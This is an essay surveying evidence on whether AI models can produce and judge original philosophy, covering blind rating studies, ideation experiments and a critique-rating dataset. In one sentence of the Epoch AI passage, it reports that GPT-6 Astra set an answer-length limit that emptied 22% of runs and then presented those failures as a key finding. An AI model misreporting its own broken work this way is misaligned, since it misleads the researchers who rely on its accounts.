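For *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), Meng, Ye and colleagues recruited 11 philosophy professors in 2023 to write answers, and 16 philosophy students and scholars to rate the quality of answers. They repeated the procedure every year until 2025.

Each year the raters first filled in questionnaires about AI and did an interview. Each rater then proposed at least two questions that they thought would best separate human answers from AI answers, and the raters reviewed one another's proposals. For one question, the writer had to argue rigorously that people have free will. For another, the writer had to defend the view that beauty is objective against a colleague who points out how much taste varies between cultures. Each professor answered one randomly chosen question, and an OpenAI model answered all of them, each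 in a new session. The model was GPT-3.5 in the first year, GPT-4 in the second and GPT-4.5 in the third. Finally, the raters scored the anonymous, mixed answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, using a rubric they had designed together.

In 2023 the AI answers averaged 2.85 and the human answers 3.45. In 2024 the averages were almost equal, at 3.75 for the AI answers and 3.82 for the human ones. In 2025 the AI answers scored higher, averaging 4.35 compared with 3.91 for the human answers.

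The human average rose by 0.46 over this period, although the same 11 professors wrote the answers. The raters chose new questions each year and some raters left, so a 4 in 2025 may not mean the same as a 4 in 2023. Comparing the two averages within each year is safer. The AI average went from 0.60 below the human average to 0.44 above it, a relative gain of 1.04 points, while the AI average itself rose by 1.50.

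These are the average scores for 2025:

| Quality | AI | Human | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Clarity | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Coherence | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Argumentative rigour | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Philosophical depth | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Originality | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

The AI's lead was largest on coherence, which was scored on smooth language and logical structure, and smallest on originality. Excluding the scores for accuracy, clarity and coherence, the AI averages about 4.10 and the professors 3.73. This reduces the lead only from 0.44 to 0.37, so good presentation doesn't account for most of it, provided the raters judged each quality separately.

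Raters may not have judged the arguments' rigour separately from their organisation. A well-organised argument can easily look more rigorous than it is, because a good impression of one quality raises people's opinion of others (the "halo effect"). Researchers could test for this by rewriting the professors' arguments in the model's style and asking new raters to score them.

The raters defined the originality scale so that an answer earned 1 for restating existing views, 3 for connecting different views into a new understanding, and 5 if it could advance the current scholarly discussion. An answer could therefore earn a 3 by combining existing ideas well, without adding a new distinction, argument or principle. Both averages were closer to 3 than to 5. The method also didn't include a literature search, so an old idea could pass as original if the rater had never seen it. This probably favours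 the model, whose training data contain far more philosophy than any rater has read.

### What the raters said in interviews

In the interviews, the raters denied that AI had the abilities their scores seemed to imply. In 2023 most of them were hostile to it or knew little about it, and one professor called ChatGPT "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most accepted it as an assistant for tasks like sorting different philosophers' definitions of the sublime. By 2025 they had developed principled objections. One professor argued that philosophy grows out of living in the world and being frustrated by it, so a system without such a life has no real philosophical problems. The raters agreed that AI was good at formal logic and at reproducing knowledge, but did not think it capable of original thought.

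Meng and colleagues call the clash a paradox and suggest that the rubric missed things the raters valued, such as the courage to commit to a position. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes a later version of the study in which the researchers conclude that philosophers failed to update their beliefs as the systems improved. Weinberg mentions the cynical reading, that philosophers were defensively changing their standards. The researchers prefer to say that AI led participants to reconsider what is irreducibly human in philosophy. Weinberg suspects there is some truth in both.

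Each year's interview came before that year's blind rating, which weakens the charge that the raters ignored their own scores. When they gave their 2025 interviews, the AI answers had never scored higher than the human ones. Meng and colleagues report no later interviews, so it is unclear whether seeing the 2025 results would have changed the raters' minds. The published averages also don't show how each rater scored the answers, and the raters who were most dismissive in interviews may have given the AI the lowest marks.

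Many of the objections were about the author, but a blind rating assesses only the text. Someone who found a good argument in a random word generator's output could praise the argument without crediting the generator with any thought. Chiodo (2026) similarly argues in *What AI philosophers lack* that AI philosophy cannot replace human philosophy because it lacks something human philosophy has. High scores for anonymous answers can't refute a view like this, because it implies nothing about scores.

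Other objections were about the text. One rater complained in 2024 that the AI's syntheses merely combined concepts that seldom appear together. The 2025 originality scores are only weak evidence against this, since the rubric gave a respectable mark for combining ideas well. Another rater had tried to show that an AI argument for free will led to an absurd conclusion, and reported that the system only repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. The blind test could not detect this weakness, because its raters, like the participants in the Dennett experiment, read single answers and could not argue back.

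### How much weight the scores can bear

The study is small, and its rater counts are inconsistent. It had 16 raters in 2023, nine of them students. According to the text, two raters left in 2024 and two more in 2025, which would leave 12, but the list of participants shows 14 in 2025. Only four of those 14 were students, but just five were professors, so most of the raters were still judging answers by people senior to them. They could recognize a bad argument, but they may have been less likely than specialists to notice that a polished answer had missed the latest objection.

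The number of human answers matters even more. With one answer per professor, the human average for each year rests on 11 texts. If just one of them had scored two points higher on originality in 2025, the human average would have risen by 0.18 and almost closed the gap. Meng and colleagues report no significance tests and no measure of how much scores varied, and they state that data analysis is still going on. Suppose scores typically differed by half a point from one answer to another, and the model answered 11 questions. Chance alone would then typically produce a difference between the averages of about

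0.5 × √(1/11 + 1/11) ≈ 0.21.

On that assumption, the originality lead of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. The overall lead of 0.44 would be about twice what chance typically produces, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

The professors and the model also answered different sets of questions. The model answered all of them, while the professors answered questions drawn at random, so some questions may have no human answer. If the professors happened to draw harder questions, that would lower their average.

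Participants received 40 yuan a year, or roughly $6. That gives a professor little reason to polish an anonymous answer, while a model produces a complete and orderly answer every time. The study therefore compares a model's ordinary output with what professors write for almost no reward. This comparison is useful to a student deciding whether to ask a professor or a model, but it is much weaker evidence of whether GPT-4.5 could match the work that professors publish.

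The AI's result is more impressive because the raters picked questions they expected to expose a machine and most of them were sceptical of AI. Some of them probably recognised the model's style after three years of using such systems, and if so their scepticism should have lowered its marks. Meng and colleagues could have tested whether raters recognised the style by asking them to guess each answer's source, but they don't report doing so.

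The 2025 scores are fair evidence that philosophically educated readers liked GPT-4.5's short answers at least as much as hurried answers by professors, but they are not good evidence that the model was more original.

### A larger test in law

A better-designed test comes from law, which resembles philosophy in that two opposite answers can both be good. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) had 16 American professors of contract law write the kind of questions first-year students ask, and then answer some of them. The professors made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of anonymous answers, each time choosing the one they would rather give to a student. The AI answers came from two Google systems: Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning mode writes out a long chain of working before answering, and NotebookLM, which could consult the course textbook.

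The professors preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. Each of the 16 chose the AI answer in at least 56% of cases. They flagged 12% of the human answers as likely to mislead or hinder a student, compared with under 4% of the AI answers.

The professors' results varied widely. One professor's answers beat the AI answers only 3% of the time, while another's beat them 51% of the time. When the researchers combined all the comparisons into one ranking, the best professor placed between the two AI systems. An AI system can therefore beat the average professor while only matching the best one. This matters because in philosophy a few excellent arguments may be worth more than many competent ones.

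Salinas and colleagues also tested whether style explained the preference, by measuring each answer's length, structure, readability and other features of its wording. Longer answers won more often, but the AI answers won more often than these features together would predict. Meng and colleagues report no comparable check, so length alone could have helped GPT-4.5.

The law study also measured how often the professors agreed with one another. Two professors who each chose the AI answer three times out of four, for unrelated reasons, would agree about 62% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The professors agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, such as how a law should be designed, but only about 65% of the time on questions that applied the law to invented facts. The evidence that they were applying a shared standard is therefore strongest for policy questions, which are also the closest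 to philosophy.

However, the professors were choosing explanations for beginners, which should be clear and correct and cover the main points, but don't need a new idea. The study makes it more believable that AI answers really were better than the human ones on several of the qualities Meng and colleagues considered, but it provides little evidence about originality.

### What raters cannot see in one anonymous answer

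A high score on a conceptual question does not mean that the answer is true. A fair-minded rater could give a 5 for rigour to both an essay arguing that people have free will and one arguing that they don't, though at most one of the conclusions is right. Raters can recognise a missing step or an overlooked objection, but they can't check the premise on which the two essays differ. An average score therefore can't establish progress by Chalmers's strict measure, which requires agreement on true answers.

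Scores for single answers also don't measure how much a thousand answers would add. Suppose a model gives nearly the same clever argument every time someone asks it about free will. Each rater who sees the argument once may call it original, even though the repeated answers add almost nothing new. To measure what AI adds, researchers would have to collect many answers to the same question and count the distinct arguments, but Meng and colleagues had only one AI answer per question.

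Hiding the author can also remove useful evidence. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) presents an argument by Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the researchers behind the Dennett experiment, that knowing who wrote a text helps readers judge its worth. If a respected Kant scholar makes a surprising claim about Kant, readers have some reason to think it has support before they check. A commenter on the article doubted the assumption that human experts think better than models do. Even if they don't, readers can still use an author's record, and could in principle keep one for a model. Losing this evidence matters little for a one-page answer that a rater can check line by line, but it matters more for a long paper, where readers take many claims about other people's work on trust.

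### Longer texts and newer models

Blind tests of longer work have been less favourable to AI, at least outside philosophy. *LitReview Arena* (2026) had experts compare literature reviews by people and by AI systems, and they ranked the human drafts first. An AI judge reversed the result, giving the human drafts an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness and those by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a score of 2,490. In chess, where this scale comes from, a player rated that far below an opponent would almost never win.

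In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave higher scores to AI-written machine learning papers than to comparable human ones. The researchers then asked two people to judge each of the 15 pairs where the AI reviewers had most strongly favoured the AI paper. These judges preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33% of the time, and called the rest ties. This shows that the AI reviewers' strongest preferences were a poor guide to human opinion, but 30 judgements on specially selected pairs can't be used to estimate how often people prefer human papers in general.

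These results make it risky to update older studies by replacing the human raters with a model. Salinas and colleagues did this for systems released after their professors finished rating in August 2025. They first confirmed that their AI judge could reproduce the professors' majority verdicts. The judge then ranked every newer model above the human instructors, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at the top. But the professors' verdicts covered only the two older systems, so matching them doesn't show whether the judge is right about the newer ones.

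Models have improved greatly since GPT-4.5, so Meng and colleagues' scores probably understate how well current systems would do on short answers. The scores are a weaker guide to essays, which require an author to sustain an argument for many pages and decide which objections deserve a reply. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes ongoing efforts to measure how well AI can produce philosophical research. In one of them, the *AI Philosophy Competition*, a committee that includes Chalmers will judge essays written mainly by AI, with results due at the end of January 2027.

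## Are AI's philosophical ideas new, and how can newness be tested?

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist and philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. For example, philosophers already know that making two copies of a teletransported traveller raises a problem for the psychological view of identity, so a student who works this out alone is creative only in the psychological sense. The originality scores that Meng and colleagues collected measured whether an answer looked new to the person marking it, which is different from both kinds of creativity. If AI is to add to philosophy, some of its ideas have to be both historically new and good. Newness is not enough, since a random string of philosophical terms is almost always new.

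### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also sorted creative ideas by how people arrive at them. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people had kept apart. Pascal's wager, for example, takes gamblers' method of weighing stakes against odds and applies it to belief in God. If God exists, the believer's reward is infinite, so even a small chance that God exists makes belief the better bet.

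Exploratory creativity means finding out what an accepted way of thinking allows. In population ethics, for example, someone who assumes that a population's value depends only on its members' welfare can try different formulas. One adds up everyone's welfare, and another takes the average. A "critical-level" formula subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding, so if the amount is 5, adding a life with a welfare of 2 makes the outcome worse. Philosophers could find this formula without giving up their starting assumption.

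Transformational creativity changes a way of thinking so that people can have ideas it used to rule out. Before Saul Kripke's 1970 lectures, most analytic philosophers assumed that if something could not have been otherwise, people could in principle know it without observation. Kripke's counterexample used Hesperus and Phosphorus, the ancient names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. Nothing can be different from itself, so Hesperus could not have been a different thing from Phosphorus. But people needed astronomy to discover that they are the same, and the old assumption ruled out truths of this kind.

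These categories overlap. Kripke's idea could also count as a combination, since he drew on modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. But the categories make it easier to say what a model can or cannot do. A model can clearly list fifty formulas for the value of a population, but it is much less clear that it could do what Kripke did.

### Is recombination a fault?

A good deal of admired human philosophy began when someone applied a view from one field to another. This weakens the common complaint that AI philosophy only recombines existing ideas, without adding a new distinction, argument or principle.

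Reflective equilibrium is an example. In 1955 Nelson Goodman wrote that people justify rules of inference by amending any rule that licenses an inference they are unwilling to accept, and rejecting any inference that breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Rawls applied this account to justice and credited Goodman with it. Philosophers often make smaller moves of this kind. Someone who has seen a defence of pluralism in one field, the view that several rival accounts are each correct for some purpose, may ask whether it would also work in a neighbouring field. A model trained on both literatures is well suited to generating such questions.

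*Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (Kumar, Ghosal et al., 2024) opens with the advertising executive James Webb Young's remark that an idea is just "a new combination of old elements". If Young is right, the complaint that models only recombine old ideas is true, but it is equally true of Pascal. Mathematics provides a stricter example. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude consists entirely of permitted steps, yet nobody had found it before. Old steps can therefore make a new argument, and how old a piece of work looks depends on how finely one breaks it down.

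A better version of the complaint is that models may not choose well among possible combinations, or do the further work that makes one useful. Noichl's models extracted 6,059 positions from articles on the philosophy of AI. These can be paired in more than 18 million ways, and nearly all of the pairs are worthless. Rawls had to see that Goodman's account was worth applying to ethics, and then adapt it. For example, he decided which moral judgements should count, excluding those that people make when they are frightened or stand to gain. That was a new distinction, so his work was more than recombination. Experiments can test whether models select and adapt ideas this well.

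### One AI idea among three from an encyclopedia

The AI researcher Jacob Pfau designed a test specifically for philosophical ideas. Pfau describes the procedure in *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on the prediction-market site Manifold, where people can bet on the result. The test's standard of comparison is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is written by specialists.

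1. Pfau recruits three judges who have a philosophy degree or are studying for one.
2. Each judge receives summaries, of less than a page each, of three ideas from the encyclopedia that the judge doesn't already know. The previous judge prepares them.
3. Pfau, in consultation with the previous judge, adds one AI-generated idea, chosen to give the AI the best chance.
4. The judge ranks the four ideas by how impressive it would be if a peer had come up with them.
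5. The AI passes that judge if its idea comes third or higher, and it passes the test if it passes at least two of the three judges.

The AI's idea must be original, which Pfau defines as differing from earlier ideas at least as much as one section of the encyclopedia differs from another. He told a trader that an AI that produced only ideas already in the literature would fail. Each summary describes the most similar earlier work. For an encyclopedia idea, this means work from before the idea was published, so the judge compares Kripke with what philosophers thought before him. Pfau allows any amount of prompting or further training, but the prompt may not contain ideas from the same subfield as the answer. This rule is meant to stop a person from supplying the idea and having the model write it up. The *AI Philosophy Competition* handles the same problem by requiring entrants to explain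 how they produced each essay.

In an earlier version of the test, Pfau chose all the encyclopedia ideas himself. After a trader pointed out that he could help the AI by choosing dull ones, he handed most of that job to the judges. Other choices still favour the AI, because its idea is the best Pfau can find, while the encyclopedia ideas deliberately vary in how interesting they are. Another trader objected that an undergraduate degree is not much of a qualification for a judge, because people's standards rise as they learn more philosophy.

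By 13 December 2025, Pfau had written instructions for the judges, and the market gave the AI a 16% chance of passing. A search did not find a result for the test, so it is unclear whether he ran it.

### How hard is it not to come last?

In November 2025 Pfau posted a rough model of the test, which he had got from GPT. Let *q* be the chance that a judge ranks the AI idea above any one encyclopedia idea. The AI comes last only if it loses to all three, so the chance that it passes a judge is

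*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)³,

and the chance that it passes at least two of the three judges is

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If *q* is 0.25, *p* is about 0.58 and the AI passes the whole test about 62% of the time. If *q* is only 0.10, it still passes about 18% of the time. So an AI whose ideas usually lose to those in the encyclopedia would have a fair chance of passing.

Pfau guessed that models would match the encyclopedia at about the level of a future "GPT-6.5", which he took to be 200 Elo points above the models of the time. A player 200 Elo points behind wins about a quarter of the time, which gave him a value close to 0.25. He used this to reach an estimate of 60%. He thought that was too high, but that the market's 10% was too low.

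The formula's result is too high because it treats the three comparisons as independent, like coin tosses. Suppose the AI idea is exactly as good as the other three. Each of the four ideas is then equally likely to come last, so the AI should pass a judge 3/4 of the time. But *q* is 1/2 in this case, so the formula gives 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8. All three comparisons involve the same AI idea, so losing one suggests that it is weak and makes further losses more likely. It loses to the first encyclopedia idea with probability 1/2, to the second with probability 2/3 given that loss, and to the third with probability 3/4 given both losses. The probability that it comes last is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

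A standard model of ranking can correct for this. Give each encyclopedia idea a strength of 1 and the AI idea a strength of 1/3, and suppose that the judge picks the best idea, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probabilities proportional to strength. The AI then beats a single encyclopedia idea a quarter of the time, as before. It comes last if the judge passes over it three times, which has a probability of

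3/(3 + 1/3) × 2/(2 + 1/3) × 1/(1 + 1/3) ≈ 0.58.

So the AI passes a judge about 42% of the time, whereas Pfau's formula gives 58%. Other ranking models would give somewhat different figures.

| Chance of beating one encyclopedia idea | Passes the test, by Pfau's formula | Passes the test, by the ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.50 | 96% | 84% |

The bottom row shows that the AI would also have an 84% chance of passing if judges ranked the ideas at random. This is a more serious problem than the formula, because a pass would be equally likely whether the AI's ideas were as good as the encyclopedia's or the judges couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones after reading a page about each. A failure would be more informative, since an AI that matched the encyclopedia would fail only 16% of the time. One remedy is to recruit many more judges and include an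 idea that everyone should rank last, to check that they do.

### Rating research ideas before and after the work

The best evidence on how well experts can judge the newness of a short proposal comes from computer science. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) to each write a proposal for a new way of prompting a model. They also used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to build an AI system that looked up related papers, generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. A model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers then reviewed them without knowing their source.

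On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The humans probably didn't submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI proposals were also nearly a third longer, which may have raised their scores.

The reviewers agreed only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked how often the two groups' scores sorted ideas into the same top and bottom quarters. The groups matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 71.9% for papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, whose reviewers could see finished experiments. Philosophers ranking one-page summaries might agree more or less than this, but such low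 agreement makes the worry about random judges in Pfau's test realistic.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 of the ideas carried out, 24 from the AI and 19 from humans. They randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the papers blind. The average novelty score fell from 5.78 to 4.73 for the AI ideas and stayed at about 4.9 for the human ones. Overall scores fell from 5.38 to 3.41 for the AI ideas and from 4.60 to 3.97 for the human ones. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure. Their final scores were also slightly lower than those of the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

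The fall in effectiveness scores makes sense, because the first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work and often assumed it would. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because how well a method works doesn't affect how new it is. The first reviewers' novelty scores may have partly reflected general enthusiasm, since their scores for novelty and excitement were strongly correlated, at 0.72. Or a full paper may have made it easier to see how close the method was to earlier work. Either way, the short proposals made the AI ideas look newer than they did later, and short summaries of philosophical ideas could do the same.

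Philosophers could copy this design. They would take anonymous one-page ideas, some from AI and some from colleagues, and spend a few weeks turning each into a paper with objections and replies. Other philosophers would rate the ideas before this work and the papers after it. It would be hard to keep the original ideas intact. Si and colleagues let their researchers change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. But developing a philosophical argument largely means repairing it, so a talented author might turn a poor AI idea into a good paper, and the AI would get the credit.

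### How many different ideas?

Of the 4,000 ideas the AI system generated on each topic, only about 200 were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. As the system produced more, the share of new ideas kept falling. Si and colleagues counted two ideas as duplicates if a program that compares meanings scored their similarity above 0.8. The exact number depends on that threshold, but the total output clearly overstates how many different ideas the system had. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) extends this approach by comparing the spread of AI ideas with the spread of ideas in human papers.

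Newer models produce a wider range of ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI ideas derived from their own papers. Models without a reasoning mode produced similar ideas, while reasoning models produced more varied ones. But no model suggested unprompted that an expected effect might not exist, which human scientists do more freely. Philosophers do something similar when they argue that a supposed problem is not a problem, and it would be worth testing whether models also fail to do this unprompted.

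The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. If philosophers have the same tastes, they will give lower ratings to the most original ideas, whether a person or an AI produced them. Evans also reports that models did worst in fields with many competing approaches and changing theories, where good work depends on interpretation, and this description fits philosophy better than chemistry.

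Most of the evidence from late 2026 suggests that models are better at developing ideas than at coming up with them. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the research was rigorous but less novel than human research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

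Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results as it would an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that in November 2026 none of six recent models met the standard. In the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) describes an earlier round, in which models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

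That mistake has no close equivalent in philosophy, but a philosophical author can still reuse ideas or settle for a first attempt. These problems matter more in philosophy because the author has no failed experiment as a reason to think again. Still, all of this evidence is about empirical research. Models might be better suited to a field in which a good idea needs only an argument, and studies of laboratories and political scientists can't rule that out.

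### Searching for an earlier statement

Ratings can at most show that an idea looks new, so someone has to search the literature to find out whether it is. In the first study by Si and colleagues, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why a proposal was not novel. Reviewers of philosophical ideas could do the same.

Philosophical precedents are hard to find because authors in different traditions put the same point in different words. Gettier published his cases of justified true belief without knowledge in 1963, but Bertrand Russell had described one in 1948, in which a man looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave a similar example in the eighth century, about a thirsty traveller who sees a mirage, believes there is water ahead, and finds water under a rock when he arrives. A keyword search for "justified true belief"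 would have found neither. A thorough search would have to look separately for the conclusion, the argument and the example, and involve specialists in more than one tradition.

Even then, a search that finds no earlier statement of an idea doesn't prove that the idea is new. Suppose that 80 of a model's 100 ideas have been stated before, and that a search finds the precedent 70% of the time. It catches 56 of the old ideas and misses 24, so only 20 of the remaining 44 ideas are new. If the search finds 95% of precedents, 20 of the remaining 24 are new. Researchers could measure a search's success rate by planting old ideas in unfamiliar wording among the model's ideas and counting how many the search catches.

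Models could do much of the reading, since they can recognise an argument in different words and across languages. Letting them decide whether an idea is new would be risky. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, published in October 2026 by the non-profit AI institute Ai2, reported that small changes to how researchers set up the evaluation can produce very different verdicts from models. It is safer to ask a model for the closest earlier passages and let a specialist decide whether they contain the idea. The specialist can then easily spot a made-up reference, but not a passage the model missed.

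An idea can still have value if someone else had it first. Few epistemologists drew Gettier's conclusion from Russell's earlier clock example, and Gettier's paper changed epistemology. On Dellsén and colleagues' account, his paper can still count as progress. A model could also make progress this way, by reviving a forgotten argument and showing why it matters to a current debate.

### Asking an old model for a later idea

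Researchers could avoid the search by choosing an idea whose date they already know, training a model only on earlier texts, and seeing whether it arrives at the idea. For example, they might use texts up to 1962 and ask the model to assess the claim that knowledge is justified true belief. If it produced a Gettier case, it would have been creative in Boden's psychological sense, which would be good evidence that the method could also produce ideas new to everyone. The researchers wouldn't have to judge the idea's quality themselves, because philosophers have already been assessing it for sixty years.

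Later editions and misdated scans can slip Gettier's argument into training data meant to predate it. Russell's clock does predate it and so belongs in the data, which means the model might only have to notice what an existing example shows. A prompt that asks for a counterexample also reveals that there is one, when part of Gettier's achievement was to doubt a definition that others accepted. A fairer test would ask about many definitions, most of them without a known refutation, and record how often the model attacks the right one. The judges would also need to give credit for different but equally good objections, or the test would measure only how well the model reproduces the historical ones.

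Far less text survives from before 1963 than current models train on, so a model trained only on that text would probably reason worse. If it failed, researchers couldn't tell whether models in general lack originality or this one was too weak.

An alternative is to use a current model and an idea published after its training ended. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, did this for machine learning. They chose a training technique that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, and asked AI agents to find an innovation that would improve performance as much. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best achieved only 15% of the technique's improvement. The agents could find a different technique, because the test measured how much performance improved, not whether they had found the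 same idea.

Philosophy has no measure of performance. Researchers could ask a current model for objections to a theory and compare them with the objections that philosophers published in the following year. They would learn how often the model predicted philosophers' objections, but it might take decades to find out which of those objections were valuable.

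## Can AI models tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones?

A careful reader can often see within minutes that an objection rests on a misreading of the theory it targets, even though philosophers may take decades to decide whether other objections succeed. Referees and teachers use this skill whenever they read a paper or an essay. A model with this skill would be useful even if it never produced an original idea, because it could pick out the few good arguments among the thousands that other models can generate.

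### Judging the argument instead of the conclusion

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) test this skill in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* by asking models how good a particular objection to a particular statement of a view is. They don't ask whether a view such as utilitarianism is true, because nobody can look up the answer.

In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, and Bob thinks of two objections. The first uses trolley cases. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to save the five. The outcomes are the same, so something besides outcomes seems to matter. The second is that utilitarianism has a problem if the universe contains infinite welfare, because then no act can increase the total. Alice and Bob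 may never agree about utilitarianism, but they can probably agree that both objections are sensible and that the trolley objection is more central. They can also agree that it relies on an intuition, while a careful version of the infinity objection would be hard to dispute.

Judging an objection is even easier when the judge can see the text it responds to. If Alice limited her claim to finite populations, the infinity objection is almost irrelevant. If she already discussed trolley cases, a critic who merely mentions them adds little. Without her text, judges would have to guess what she said, and those who guessed differently would give different scores.

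Cooper and colleagues find it hard to justify these claims in theory, so they appeal to experience. Few big philosophical debates have ended, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and textbooks mainly teach arguments. This supports the claim that people can agree about arguments. Whether judging arguments well leads to true conclusions is less clear. As evidence, Cooper and colleagues say that people normally reach philosophical conclusions by weighing arguments, but this doesn't show that the method works. Two judges could agree on the score of every objection to utilitarianism and still disagree about whether the objections together refute it.

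### What the experts scored

The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions in ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics, AI safety and other subjects. The positions are short texts, mostly from books, magazines, blogs and online forums, with some from students' coursework. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. To make the dataset difficult, the researchers had models generate many critiques and selected some on which the best AI judges disagreed.

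Human experts then scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven items:

| Item | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader pin down what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument? |
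| Single issue | Does the critique keep to one point? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

Raters choose a critique's overall score by starting from the product of its centrality and strength, then adjusting for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Suppose an author thinks that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance. Disproving X would lower that to 50%, a reduction of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critic only makes X half as likely, the strength is 1/2 and the product is 1/6, which matches the one-sixth fall in the chance of Z, from 75% to 62.5%.

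Under the rubric, appeals to authority don't count, so a critic of dualism who says only that most philosophers reject it gets a strength score of 0. A complaint that the author ignores the complexity of the issue counts as dead weight unless the critic names a complexity. Raters must also score a familiar objection as if they had never heard it, so that novelty doesn't affect the score. Rating a short text and critique usually took between five and fifteen minutes.

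### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers think that purely factual premises can never establish what anyone ought to do. One position in the dataset offers a supposed counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Both premises seem to describe facts about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, the conclusion is a moral obligation, and it follows from the premises.

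One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, so it could be true even if nobody had any obligations, just as it can be true that someone believes the Earth is flat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the same critique 0.9. It correctly noted that the premise describes a belief, but then praised the critic for finding a moral claim hidden in it.

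A better critique attacks the second premise by arguing that it is a moral claim, because if everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Those scores are easier to question than the zeros, because a defender of the argument might deny that the premise is a moral claim. If Aunt Dahlia had beliefs only about the weather, the premise could be true in a world without obligations. But the defender would still have to answer this critique, whereas the first one misreads the argument.

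Cooper and colleagues consider Opus 4's mistake fairly typical, in that the model reached a verdict without thinking much. Models reasoned more thoroughly when the prompt included examples of rated critiques, which prevented some of these mistakes.

### Measuring a judge's mistakes

Averaging how far a model's scores are from the experts' can be misleading. The average overall score in the dataset is a little over 0.3, and only a few of the best models have a lower average squared difference from the experts' scores than a program that gives every critique that average.

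Cooper and colleagues therefore check whether a model puts critiques of the same position in the right order. For each pair, the penalty is

- the difference between the expert's two scores, if the model reverses their order,
- half that difference, if the model scores them equally,
- zero, if the model gets the order right.

The weighted pairwise ranking error rate is the average penalty over all pairs of critiques for a position, averaged again over all positions. Suppose an expert gives three critiques 0.95, 0.35 and 0.05, and a model swaps the first two. It gets one of the three pairs wrong, with a penalty of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.6, so its error is 0.6/3 = 0.20. Swapping the last two instead would give an error of 0.3/3 = 0.10.

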